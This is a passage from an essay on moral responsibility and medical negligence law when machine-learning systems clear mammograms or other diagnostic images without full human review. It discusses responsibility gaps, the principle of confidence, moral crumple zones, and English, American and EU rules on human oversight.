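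Random assignment also meant that the radiologists in MASAI regularly practised without the system. In a hospital that uses it for every mammogram, radiologists would lose that practice, so their unaided reading might decline even though it held up in the trial. A hospital could schedule some sessions without the system, but it would lose part of the time the system saves.

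## Philosophical accounts of responsibility without verification

If a hospital lets a system clear images that no radiologist reads, some of the women it clears will have cancer. Cancers will also be missed when a radiologist has time to glance at an all-clear but not to verify it. Whether anyone is to blame for such an error depends on what a person must have been able to do and know to deserve blame.

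### Control and knowledge

Aristotle excused people who acted under compulsion or through ignorance, and most later accounts of moral responsibility keep both ideas. They hold a person responsible for an outcome only if it depended on her choice (the control condition) and she knew, or should have known, what her choice might lead to (the knowledge condition). Ignorance does not excuse someone who could easily have found out and had a duty to do so.

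Verdicchio and Perin are compatibilists, who hold that people can control their choices and be responsible for them even when upbringing and circumstances have shaped those choices. In their view, it is enough that a person deliberates normally in normal circumstances and can recognise the act as her own. Software cannot recognise an act as its own, so they reject blaming the system. People can suspend, reprogram or ban a faulty system, but only to prevent further harm.

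In the missed-cancer case, the physician had some control because she could have read the image herself, though she might still have missed the cancer. With an autonomous system, she would have had no control, because nobody would have shown her the image.

She also had only part of the relevant knowledge. She should have known the system misses some cancers (about one for every 118 all-clears in the British test), but she did not know this woman's was one of them. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred does not deserve blame for a death just because she knew the rate, though she would deserve it if she had ignored a warning sign or skipped a step.

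The people who built the system set its threshold and so decided roughly how many cancers it would miss, but they never met the patient or saw her image. Nobody both knew that this output was wrong and had the power to correct it.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias developed this problem into a general argument and coined the term "responsibility gap."

1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can control it and foresee it well enough.
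2. A learning machine follows rules that it derived from data and that nobody wrote.
3. So neither its maker nor its user can control or foresee what it will do in a particular case.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it causes in that case.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they cause has no responsible author.

His argument fits machines that keep learning during use better than it fits most diagnostic systems, which stay the same between updates. The developers of a mammography system can't foresee which cancers it will miss, but they can estimate how many. His conclusion follows in their case only if responsibility requires foreseeing more than the number of missed cancers.

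One reply is that medicine has always had such gaps in responsibility. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, give the example of physicians prescribing drugs that will seriously harm a few patients, when nobody can say in advance which ones. Society has accepted this risk and has rules for compensating the victims, so nobody looks for a culprit each time. Careful radiologists also miss some cancers, and they do not deserve blame for it.

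Kempt and Nagel don't think compensation is enough when a diagnosis is wrong. They argue that if a physician could leave the diagnosis to an accurate machine, nobody would be responsible for a mistaken one. Compensation would pay for the harm, but the patient would still have no one who could account for the diagnosis.

Another reply is that physicians and hospitals are responsible for choosing to rely on the system. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. In the same way, a physician or hospital that adopts a poorly tested system is responsible for the cancers the system misses.

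Tracing a missed diagnosis back to the decision to rely on the system gives less reason to blame the physician if the system was well tested. Drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, but relying on a good system may be right. If 118 physicians each accept one all-clear on the same evidence, and one of their patients has cancer, that patient's physician made the same choice as the other 117 and had worse luck. If they did nothing wrong, it is hard to see what she did wrong. Tracing identifies someone who must justify the decision to rely on the system, but if the justification is good, nobody deserves blame.

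A person can also take responsibility in advance. Before a system goes into use, a hospital's medical director could promise to answer for its errors, which would mean telling patients what happened, arranging compensation and correcting the cause. She would not deserve blame for an error she could neither foresee nor prevent, but she would still have a duty to the patient, much as a parent has a duty to pay for a window that a child breaks. The promise would be worth little if she could not switch the system off.

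These replies don't identify someone to blame for every missed cancer, but patients don't need that if somebody owes them an explanation and a remedy. A machine's mistake is harder to explain than a radiologist's. A radiologist can say what she saw and why she thought it harmless, but with an opaque system there is only its result and its record.

### Disagreeing with a machine that gives no reasons

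Kempt and Nagel examine what happens when a physician and a system reach different diagnoses. Two physicians who disagree are usually peers, with similar training and the same evidence, so each should become less confident on learning of the disagreement. They can then exchange reasons, and one may point out a shadow on a scan that the other overlooked. This lets them justify their final diagnosis, even if it is wrong.

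A physician can't discuss the reasons for a diagnosis with an opaque system. If she changes its settings until the output looks sensible, the output only reflects her own opinion. She must either adopt a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without knowing why it is wrong. Since she is responsible for the final diagnosis, she has to justify her choice.

Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation software will solve the verification problem. One such method, LIME, makes small changes to the input and records how the output changes, to show which features mattered. But the physician must use her own medical assumptions to turn those features into reasons. The resulting explanation is partly her own reasoning, so it can't serve as an independent check on that reasoning.

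Grote and Berens (2020) raise the same problem in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*. In a passage that Funer quotes, they ask whether a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm should wake her superior for another opinion. The superior might reasonably be angry, since the algorithm has already given a clear diagnosis. Grote and Berens conclude that the evidence and reasons available to the clinician do very little to settle the disagreement.

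That may be too pessimistic, because track records are evidence too. If a physician is right in 90% of cases and a machine in 95%, with two possible answers and independent errors, they will disagree in 14% of cases, and the machine will be right in about two-thirds of those. The physician then has a reason to follow the machine, even though she can't say what she overlooked.

Kempt and Nagel would reply that relying on track records selects a diagnosis without resolving the disagreement, since a track record is the same for every patient and doesn't concern this patient's image. They are right, but a patient might well care more about whether the diagnosis is correct than how well it is argued. A more practical difficulty is that hospitals seldom know how accurate a particular physician is. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since some cancers are hard for everyone to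 see.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a way to combine a clinician's opinion with an algorithm's without exchanging reasons. Each assigns a probability to every possible diagnosis, and the method adds the two probabilities for each diagnosis and rescales the sums to total 100%. If the clinician gives pneumonia 70% and heart failure 30%, and the algorithm gives them 20% and 80%, the combined figures are 45% and 55%. This always produces an answer, but it gives a poor algorithm as much weight as a good one. The clinician may also struggle to explain to her patient why heart failure is now the more likely diagnosis.

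Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes her diagnosis first. If the system's diagnosis matches hers, she needs no further opinion, and if it differs, she must ask another physician. They compare the system to an excellent colleague who gives a conflicting second opinion and dies before she can discuss it with him. In their view, she may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. Many people would think she should at least consider it in an emergency, but the example does support asking someone else when there is time.

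The rule could save a lot of work where two people normally read every mammogram. In the British data, the system flagged about 6.5% of women and the first readers recalled about 5.5%, so they disagreed about at most 12%. Only those women would need a second human reading, which would cut human readings by at least 44%. Where one radiologist reads each image, as in the United States, the rule would create extra work.

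Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up much of the speed that makes these systems attractive and does little to relieve a shortage of experts. They make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for a diagnosis outweighs the concern about responsibility.

The rule also does not help a patient whose cancer both the physician and the system miss, because their agreement ends the process. And it works only if the physician makes her diagnosis before seeing the system's output. Otherwise, she may never discover that she would have disagreed. Kempt and Nagel regard looking at the output first as misuse and leave it to professional ethics to prevent.

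### The physician's authority

Funer examines how such disagreements affect the relationship between physician and patient. He calls the physician an epistemic authority, meaning someone whose medical judgement a patient has good reason to accept. Medical research describes groups of people, and the physician's expertise is in working out what it means for a particular patient. That expertise enables her to give advice, but Funer thinks the advice is legitimate only if the patient can ask for her reasons.

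If a clinician adopts an opaque output that she can't fit into the rest of her knowledge, she gives up her authority on that question. Funer concludes that she can't bear responsibility for the recommendation. He also thinks it would be wrong to leave the choice to the patient. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* agrees, because patients usually can't assess either rival expert and the clinician has a duty to act in their interests.

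Funer's conclusion about responsibility seems too strong. A family doctor often relies on a specialist's report that she couldn't have written and can't fully check. She is still responsible for choosing a suitable specialist and for noticing if the report contradicts what she knows about the patient. A physician can likewise be responsible for relying on a system without being responsible for how it reached its output.

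*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* reports what obstetricians and midwives thought about software that interprets recordings of a baby's heartbeat during labour. They wanted the software to be reliable and wanted to understand its limits, but they did not regard it as an authority. According to *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, most authors expect physicians to keep their authority and responsibility when they delegate tasks to AI. But final authority over a diagnosis doesn't by itself give a physician the knowledge to judge it.

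### Reliability or reasons

In his 2019 article, London argues that careful tests are a better guide than explanations, because theories about why treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. He adds that physicians' own judgements are partly opaque too, since other people can't inspect their thinking. He therefore wants hospitals to worry less about whether anyone can explain a system and more about whether someone has properly measured its accuracy.

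Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if there is good evidence, from outside the algorithm, that it is reliable. They also argue that explanation software doesn't solve the problem, because it is another algorithm, and a physician needs a reason to believe that it describes the first one correctly. An explanation of the explanation would raise the same question.

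This is a good argument against relying on heat maps and similar additions, but it doesn't apply to a system that people can understand directly, such as the one that measures the corpus callosum.

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability settles what a physician should do. A physician may be justified in believing that a tumour is malignant and still have to work out with the patient whether to operate. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but see this gap between justified belief and justified action as a source of reasons for fear (*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, 2021).

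Bjerring and Busch (2021) accept that physicians would have some obligation to follow systems that became more accurate than physicians are. But they believe that patients and physicians should share information and make decisions together, which is difficult when neither knows the reasons for a recommendation. Funer similarly argues, against London, that a patient can question a physician about her thinking even though it may be hidden. He adds that many medical decisions depend on values, such as how much suffering a patient would accept for a longer life.

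Physicians can give patients most of the reasons they need for a screening result without knowing how the model produced it. A woman with a clear mammogram needs to know how often such results are wrong and what symptoms should bring her back. She may also want to know whether a person looked at the image. The main value judgement is the choice of threshold, which determines how many healthy women get a false alarm for each additional cancer found, and the people who made that choice can explain it.

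Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, proposes that the values at stake in each decision should determine whether accuracy is enough without interpretability. This is a reasonable compromise, but it is hard to apply to an all-clear, which involves no treatment and seems to require no choice from the patient, even though she can die if it is wrong.

### Drugs and laboratory tests

In one important respect, the comparison with lithium supports relying on machine-learning diagnosis, since medicine already lets physicians act on good average results without verifying the individual case. A psychiatrist can't verify in advance that lithium will help a particular patient, and even if the patient improves, he might have improved without it. A psychiatrist who prescribed it properly on the evidence from trials doesn't deserve blame when it fails.

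But the psychiatrist can measure the patient's blood lithium, watch for side effects and stop the treatment. After a false all-clear, the physician usually has nothing to watch. Lithium is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas Google's mammography system needed a different threshold in London. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic system because of its record needs evidence that the system performs as well with the hospital's own patients and machines.

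Laboratory tests are a closer comparison, since they also produce information about one patient. A physician who receives a potassium level doesn't repeat the measurement. She relies on the laboratory, which regularly tests samples with known values and may question a result that differs sharply from the patient's last one. These checks can reveal an error without anyone repeating every test.

A potassium level is one piece of evidence from which the physician makes a diagnosis. An HIV test comes closer to being the diagnosis. Laboratories confirm a positive screening result with a further test, but a negative one normally stands unless the patient may have caught the virus recently. Physicians accept these negatives without verification because the test misses very few infections. Google's mammography system misses a much larger share of cancers, so its negatives don't yet deserve the same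 trust.

Machines can also fail in a different pattern from people. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a clinician's errors are largely particular to her, while a model may fail for a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it. High average accuracy would be little comfort to someone in that group. Test results do give a physician a probability for her patient if the patient resembles the people in the test, so the article overstates its case when it claims that nothing about an individual follows from a system's performance in a test population.

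### The principle of confidence

Verdicchio and Perin propose using a rule from law, the principle of confidence, to decide when reliance is acceptable. Under this principle, each participant in a shared activity may trust the others to do their duty and doesn't have to keep checking on them. A driver with a green light may assume that the cars on the side road will stop, and a surgeon may assume that the anaesthetist is doing her job.

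The trust ends when there are clear and concrete signs that someone is not taking proper care. If the driver sees a lorry approaching the red light at full speed, she has to brake, even though the lorry driver is in the wrong. The principle still allows people to do somewhat dangerous things, because society couldn't function if everyone had to guard against every possible mistake by others.

Under this principle, a physician may normally rely on a diagnostic system that its designers have tested and certified. She is not at fault if the system makes an error she had no reason to suspect. But when there are concrete signs of error, she has what Verdicchio and Perin call a "duty to contradict" the output, and she may be responsible if she follows it anyway.

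They describe two situations in which a physician can't appeal to her trust in the system. One is when she uses it for a purpose it isn't approved for. A doctor who tests a pregnant patient with IDx-DR, for example, has no right to expect a reliable result, because the system is not meant for pregnant patients. The other is when she follows the output despite serious and specific doubts about it. If a system begins to give results very different from those she is used to, she should find out whether it is working properly, with its designers' help if necessary.

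This rule spares the physician from having to prove after every error that her reliance was justified. Her remaining duty to contradict outputs gives her a reason not to accept them blindly. Verdicchio and Perin say that she always keeps moral responsibility for the final decision, but not always legal responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with excusing her for errors she couldn't have suspected, unless moral responsibility here means a duty to account for the decision rather than deserving blame for it.

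They also acknowledge that the principle was made for people. The driver can trust other drivers partly because they know the rules and face penalties for breaking them, which isn't true of software. The principle makes more sense if the physician trusts the people who built, tested and installed the system. But then it covers only errors caused by someone's neglect. A system can miss a cancer even if all these people did their work well, just as a careful radiologist can.

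### Signs that only a checker can see

Verdicchio and Perin discuss an objection by Romeo Casabona and Lazcoz Moratinos that threatens the whole proposal. A physician must act on signs of error, but she may have to examine the case to find any. In the missed-cancer case, the only sign might be a faint shadow on the mammogram. A duty to look for it would require her to read the image, but without that duty she will probably never see it. Some errors leave no visible sign. Verdicchio and Perin mention attacks that reverse a system's result by changing a few pixels too subtly for people to notice.

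They hope that explanations will provide the missing signs, so that physicians can work with "alert confidence". The evidence gives limited support for this hope. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment revealed the models' bias but did little to protect clinicians from it. Even the more transparent system for the corpus callosum explains only its positive results, so it would give no sign that an all-clear was wrong.

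Verdicchio and Perin themselves limit the principle in their conclusion. They consider it imprudent to rely on confidence when a machine-learning system is opaque, and they suggest that the physician should make her own independent diagnosis whether or not there are visible signs of a malfunction.

This brings back the verification dilemma for most modern imaging systems, because the hospital no longer saves the physician's time, one of the advantages the principle was supposed to preserve. Verdicchio and Perin could accept this result, because they care more about patients' right to an explanation than about efficiency. But they would then have to stop applying the principle to the systems where it is most needed.

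Laboratory practice suggests a way to keep more of the principle. Hospitals can arrange for the physician to receive signs of error without fully re-reading each image. The system could warn her about a blurred image or one unlike its training data, and the patient's record could alert her to a lump that doesn't fit an all-clear. Other signs appear only across many patients, such as a sudden change in the share of women the system flags, so someone at the hospital would have to watch for them.

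The physician would then have to respond to the signs that reach her, and the hospital would have to make sure that the important ones do. Some errors would still produce no warning, such as when the system can't recognise a cancer in a clear image of a typical patient. Relying on the system in such a case is reasonable only if its record is good enough for the hospital to defend leaving some cancers undetected.

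### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Rules that keep a physician in charge can also be unfair to her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

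One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but she argued that focusing on them hides how automation had shaped the situation.

A radiologist who signs hundreds of all-clears a day could end up in a similar position. Her signature implies she verified each result, but she may have had only seconds to look. If one of the women has cancer, the radiologist's name on the report is much more visible than the choice of threshold or the size of her workload. *Beyond the Algorithm* warns that human oversight can become a formality because clinicians defer to a system even when they have reasons to question it.

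Some critics make the stronger charge that the human checker is there to absorb blame. This is difficult to prove about a particular hospital, and most defenders of human review sincerely expect it to catch errors. But the wish to have someone to blame plays a part, as it did in Cios and colleagues' case for universal checking. Requiring the physician to approve every result settles who is at fault only by deciding in advance to blame her, whether or not she could have prevented the harm.

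A liability sink, the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone, is a person who bears liability for errors that others caused and were better able to prevent. A physician can be one without being the other. Her insurer may have to pay for an error that nobody blames her for, or her colleagues may blame her for an error that leads to no claim.

The criticism doesn't apply to every physician who reviews a machine's output. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, for example, the physician makes her own diagnosis before the system gives its opinion, so it is fair to ask her to account for that diagnosis. Asking her to account for an all-clear is much less fair if the hospital gives her ten seconds to review it. In that time she could notice a blurred image, the wrong patient's name or a note about a lump, so she can reasonably answer for missing those, but not for missing a faint cancer that she would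 have needed a full reading to find.

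## What the law requires of physicians and of human review

In England and the United States, a patient whose cancer was missed by a machine-learning system normally has to prove negligence to get compensation from her physician.

### Negligence in four steps

A patient who sues for negligence must show that a duty, a breach, causation and harm are each more likely than not. The duty is seldom in dispute, because a physician owes reasonable care to anyone she treats. She breaches it if her conduct falls below the standard of care. Causation requires that the patient would have avoided the harm, such as a cancer growing beyond treatment, if the physician had met that standard.

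A wrong diagnosis is therefore not negligent in itself, and causation can defeat a claim even when the breach is obvious. If a physician passed on the system's all-clear without opening the image, and a court holds that she should have read it, the patient still has to show that a proper reading would probably have found the cancer. The first readers in the British mammography test caught 43.7% of the cancers, so on that average a proper reading would probably have missed it. But the Oxford lawyer Amelie Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts are reluctant to decide one person's case on population statistics. The patient would need a radiologist to testify that a competent reader would have seen the cancer in her image. An expert who knows where the tumour was will find it easier to see than the physician would have.

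### The standard of care in England

The leading English case is *Bolam* (1957). A patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without using relaxant drugs or holding him down. Medical practice varied at the time, and the doctors were not negligent because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. A doctor can rely on such a body of opinion even if other doctors disagree.

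In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that the opinion must also have a logical basis. The doctors won too, but a court can now reject a common practice if the reasoning behind it is unsound. Berz notes that courts have used this power against doctors who did not use an available diagnostic test when a small risk of serious harm made that choice indefensible.

Under these two cases, a radiologist who does not read mammograms that the software has cleared would need to show that responsible colleagues accept the practice and that they have weighed the cancers it will miss. A measured miss rate would help her show this, though a long waiting list alone probably would not.

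In practice, guidelines often determine whether a physician is found to have acted reasonably. Following NICE guidance is strong evidence that she did, unless the guidance itself is flawed, and a physician who departs from it has to explain why. NICE's recommendation of DERM for skin lesions should therefore help a hospital defend a claim over a missed cancer, if it used the software as NICE specified.

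English physicians must also tell patients about material risks, meaning those a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz argues that this includes telling a patient when a system plays a meaningful part in her diagnosis. If the system is known to work less well for people like her, the physician may have to disclose that too. If nobody has tested it on people like her, that duty may not arise. This is awkward, because a hospital that never looks for a weakness would have less to disclose than one that finds it. But Berz adds that relying on a system that nobody has validated for the patient's group could itself be negligent.

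### The standard of care in the United States

American courts compare a physician with the average competent physician in her field under similar circumstances. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes two protections for physicians that have weakened. Physicians could once defend themselves by showing that they had followed medical custom, and under the "locality rule" courts compared them only with physicians in similar communities. By 2009, almost half of the states had replaced custom with a test of reasonable care, which allows a court to find that a whole profession's practice is out of date.

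A court can find people negligent even when they followed the custom of their trade. In 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* lost two coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have received weather warnings. Few tugs carried one, but Judge Learned Hand held that the owners were negligent because radios were cheap and useful. In 1974, the Supreme Court of Washington applied the same reasoning to ophthalmologists who had not tested a patient under 40 for glaucoma. Their profession did not require the test at that age, but the court did, because the test was cheap and the harm serious. Other courts did not follow the decision directly.

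Hand later put the idea into a formula, which says that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

> B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. English courts weigh the same considerations without the formula.

The formula could require a radiologist to re-read the images cleared by the cautious screening system described earlier, even though re-reading found only one cancer in 10,000 readings. Suppose, with invented prices, that each reading costs $10 and that tests on the healthy women she recalls add another $5 per reading. Finding one cancer then costs $150,000, so re-reading is required if a late diagnosis does more harm than that, and a jury could easily value a death above that amount.

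But this assumes that the hospital can hire as many radiologists as it likes. If it can't, a radiologist who re-reads cleared images has less time for the others, where each minute is more than 70 times as likely to be spent on a woman with cancer. The burden of re-reading then includes the cancers the radiologist would miss in those other images as a result. A hospital that uses this argument to defend leaving cleared images unread should be able to show that it spent the saved time on the riskier ones.

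### Following and overriding the system

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines when a physician who uses AI is likely to be liable. There are eight possible cases, depending on whether the system recommends standard or nonstandard care, whether the recommendation is correct, and whether the physician follows it.

| System recommends | System is | Physician follows | Physician overrides |
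|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | No injury | Injury, liability likely |
| Standard care | Wrong | Injury, no liability | No injury |
| Nonstandard care | Right | No injury | Injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Injury, liability likely | No injury |

The physician risks liability in only two of the eight scenarios, and in both she departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. HealthExec's summary of the article gives the example of a physician who rejects a recommendation of standard care to offer more personal treatment. The third scenario is the troubling one, because the law protects a physician who gives standard treatment even though the system recommended something unusual that would have saved the patient.

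The safest way to use such a system is therefore to confirm what the physician would have done anyway. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports the researchers' worry that physicians will reject better advice for this reason. The researchers expect the standard to change, though, and think courts will accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before they hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

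The matrix fits a recommended drug dose better than it fits a mammogram. A dose can be standard or nonstandard, but no guideline determines whether a particular image shows cancer. For a diagnosis, the standard of care mainly concerns how the physician reaches it. If she follows a wrong all-clear, a court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have read the image herself and seen the cancer. If she overrides a correct flag, the court would ask whether a competent radiologist could have looked at the marked spot and judged it harmless. With six false flags for every correct one, the answer would often be yes. But the flag stays in the record, and the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the software marked the tumour and the physician dismissed it.

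A false alarm usually leads to further tests and a frightened patient, and seldom to a lawsuit. Froomkin and colleagues note that in radiology, missed disease is the error most likely to lead to a malpractice claim. A physician who wants to avoid being sued will therefore accept nearly every flag and distrust every all-clear. In the accuracy formula, this physician corrects fewer false alarms and overturns more correct all-clears.

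Juries may not reason according to the matrix. Mock jurors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* considered both whether the physician had followed the AI's advice and whether her treatment was standard.

### If machines become the standard of care

Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice law to require physicians to use a system once it is demonstrably better than they are at some diagnostic task, because a reasonable physician doesn't give up a more accurate test without a good excuse. By "better" they mean that the system makes significantly fewer misses or false alarms, without making more of the other kind of error.

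Cost and training are weak excuses for not using machine-learning diagnosis, because a hospital can send images to a service anywhere in the world without installing a large machine or teaching its surgeons a new technique. Even expensive equipment can become legally required. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million, plus $1 million for installation, but hospitals could spread the cost over many patients, and failing to use one is now often malpractice.

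Courts have sometimes made a technology compulsory before its benefits were established. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined these findings, but verdicts against physicians continued. A diagnostic system that does well in early tests and worse in ordinary hospitals could become compulsory in the same way.

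Froomkin and colleagues next make an economic argument. At first, hospitals pay for both the system and the physicians who double-check it. They can save money only by employing fewer physicians, so each remaining physician has to review more cases. Eventually a reviewer can do little more than catch absurd results, although she is as liable as before. She also takes what the paper calls "a terrible malpractice risk" whenever she overrides a machine that is usually better than she is. In the end, the reviewers rebel, the cost of their insurance cancels out the savings, or insurers and hospitals remove them.

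Fewer jobs would mean fewer trainees, and after some years few experts would be left to notice a system's mistakes or label images for the next one. A sharper scanner, for example, produces images that an old system can't interpret reliably, so developers need new labelled examples. The old system can sometimes supply the labels if each patient is scanned on both scanners, but for X-rays and CT this means extra radiation. The problem gets worse if systems also choose the treatment. If a system always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, nobody will collect new evidence on whether radiation would have worked better.

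The early steps of the argument are more convincing than the later ones. Froomkin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but they also cite figures showing that radiology attracted a larger share of American applicants in 2017–18 than in any year since 2010. Britain still has too few radiologists. Labels also need not come from expert opinion, since a screening programme that records which women later develop cancer can keep supplying them even if fewer people read mammograms. The danger is clearer for chest X-rays, because the Danish test of ChestLink had to rely on specialists to say which images were abnormal.

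### Does meaningful review answer the objection to universal checking?

To prevent this decline, Froomkin and colleagues would define the standard of care as a machine plus "meaningful" review by a physician. One of several alternatives they considered would protect physicians who override a machine unless they were grossly negligent, but they fear it would encourage too many overrides. Another would tax diagnostic systems to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists, who would monitor the systems and label new data.

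The paper admits that its remedy is expensive and gives up the savings from employing fewer physicians. The remedy also can't work if reviewers are as overloaded as the paper predicts. The paper leaves it to courts to decide, case by case, how much review counts as meaningful.

Froomkin and colleagues say that if a physician and a machine together do better than the machine alone, ordinary malpractice law will require both, unless the cost is prohibitive. Their special rule therefore matters mainly once the physician adds nothing to the machine's accuracy or reduces it. From then on, patients would undergo a review that doesn't help them so that future patients have better machines and experts who can supervise those machines.

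That trade-off may be fair, but it doesn't require a physician to review every case. A few thousand independent readings a year might maintain radiologists' skills and supply new labels. A hospital could choose the cases at random or schedule sessions without the system, like those MASAI's radiologists had. The expert corps that Froomkin and colleagues discuss would serve the same purpose, although they warn that nobody would know how large to make it. They make a good argument for preserving expertise, but it doesn't answer the objection that checking every case defeats the purpose of the machine.

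### Why better average results may not create a duty

Berz rejects the first step of the argument and holds that statistical superiority alone creates no duty to use a system or to follow it. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, and it may do worse than average on a particular patient. To prove that a physician was negligent in not deferring to the system, the patient would have to show that its advantage was decisive in her own case. Physicians also can't judge the risk well, because they rarely know how closely the training data match their own patients. A system that raises average accuracy may also lower it for people with rare conditions or from groups that its developers had little data on.

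In her account, physicians have a duty to use a system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE or a medical royal college has endorsed it, and physicians have enough information about it before they start using it. This "pre-deployment transparency" covers the system's purpose, the origin of its data and its known limits. Once all three conditions are met, a physician who doesn't use the system has to explain why. The physician might say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused or that the case fell outside what the system was designed for, but general unease would not be enough.

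A duty to follow a particular output also requires that the physician be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. Berz calls this "post-deployment interpretability". Along with a 72% risk of cancer, for example, the screen might list the features behind the estimate, such as the lesion's size and growth rate, give a margin of uncertainty, and show a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data.

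Endorsement matters most here because an individual physician can't assess a neural network, but NICE can demand trials and specify which patients a system suits. This shifts part of the job of justifying a system's use to people who are able to do it.

The interpretability condition is harder to meet. Berz suggests heat maps and methods such as LIME, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. Her warning about unfamiliar patients seems more promising, because physicians can use it to judge when to doubt an output, even though it doesn't explain the output.

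Berz also considers a clinician who relies on an endorsed system that fails to flag a brain tumour. Relying on such a system is reasonable by default, but not if the clinician ignores the instructions or other evidence of disease. When the consequences are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output, the clinician may have a duty to investigate further. A missed breast cancer is grave and an opaque all-clear gives no reason, so a strict reading would require the radiologist to recheck every cleared image. Berz is wary of systems whose main purpose is efficiency, and she says that pre-sorting images doesn't free the clinician from responsibility for what the software misses. An endorsing body could soften this duty by stating which all-clears a radiologist may accept without a second look, much as laboratories accept most negative HIV tests.

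Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues partly because the two legal systems differ. Under *Bolam*, the profession sets the standard of care, while an American court that follows the *T.J. Hooper* can require more than the profession's customary practice. Part of the remaining disagreement is about timing, since Berz accepts that using a system may become part of ordinary competence once most physicians trust it for a given task.

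### When the records are missing

A patient who sues over a machine's output may be unable to find out what the machine did. English courts rarely shift the burden of proof to the defendant, but they can draw conclusions from missing evidence. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably and treated the employer's arguments with suspicion. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), by contrast, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep one.

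Berz applies these cases to diagnostic systems. If a hospital failed to keep system outputs that it had a duty to keep, a court may infer more readily that something went wrong. The side that chose to use an opaque system should not benefit from its opacity. She thinks physicians should also record how they weighed an output against the other evidence.

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. This is a short period for cancer screening, because an interval cancer may appear two years after a false all-clear, and a hospital that kept the log only for the minimum period would have deleted it by then. Other rules on medical records may require longer storage, and a prudent hospital would keep the system's output, threshold and software version until the deadline for legal claims has passed.

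A record can also mislead. If the software logs "reviewed by physician" whenever someone clicks a button, the entry may describe a review that took two seconds. A log of whether the physician opened the image, and for how long, would be better evidence for both sides of a dispute.

### What the rules on human review demand

Under negligence law, courts judge a review after someone has been harmed. Several regulations address human review before any harm occurs, and people often cite them as if they required a physician to check every diagnosis.

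Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Sending a woman home until her next screening because a program cleared her mammogram probably counts as such a decision. The duty falls on the organisation that controls the data, usually the hospital or screening programme, not the individual physician. The article allows exceptions, but for decisions based on health data the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with safeguards for the patient.

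A hospital can also avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision. European data protection authorities say that this involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. A radiologist who signs every all-clear without reviewing it would not meet this standard. But the authorities do not say that she must repeat the diagnosis from the original image.

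The EU Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a cancer risk score that radiologists almost always follow, although the case did not concern medicine. In 2025, Britain replaced its version of the article with a looser rule but kept tighter restrictions on decisions based on health data.

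The AI Act divides duties between manufacturers and the organisations that use their systems. Berz explains that a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic AI. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system's performance.

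Neither article requires a physician to verify each output. However, when a system identifies people remotely by their face or other bodily features, Article 14 of the Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The legislators therefore knew how to require case-by-case verification but didn't do so for diagnosis.

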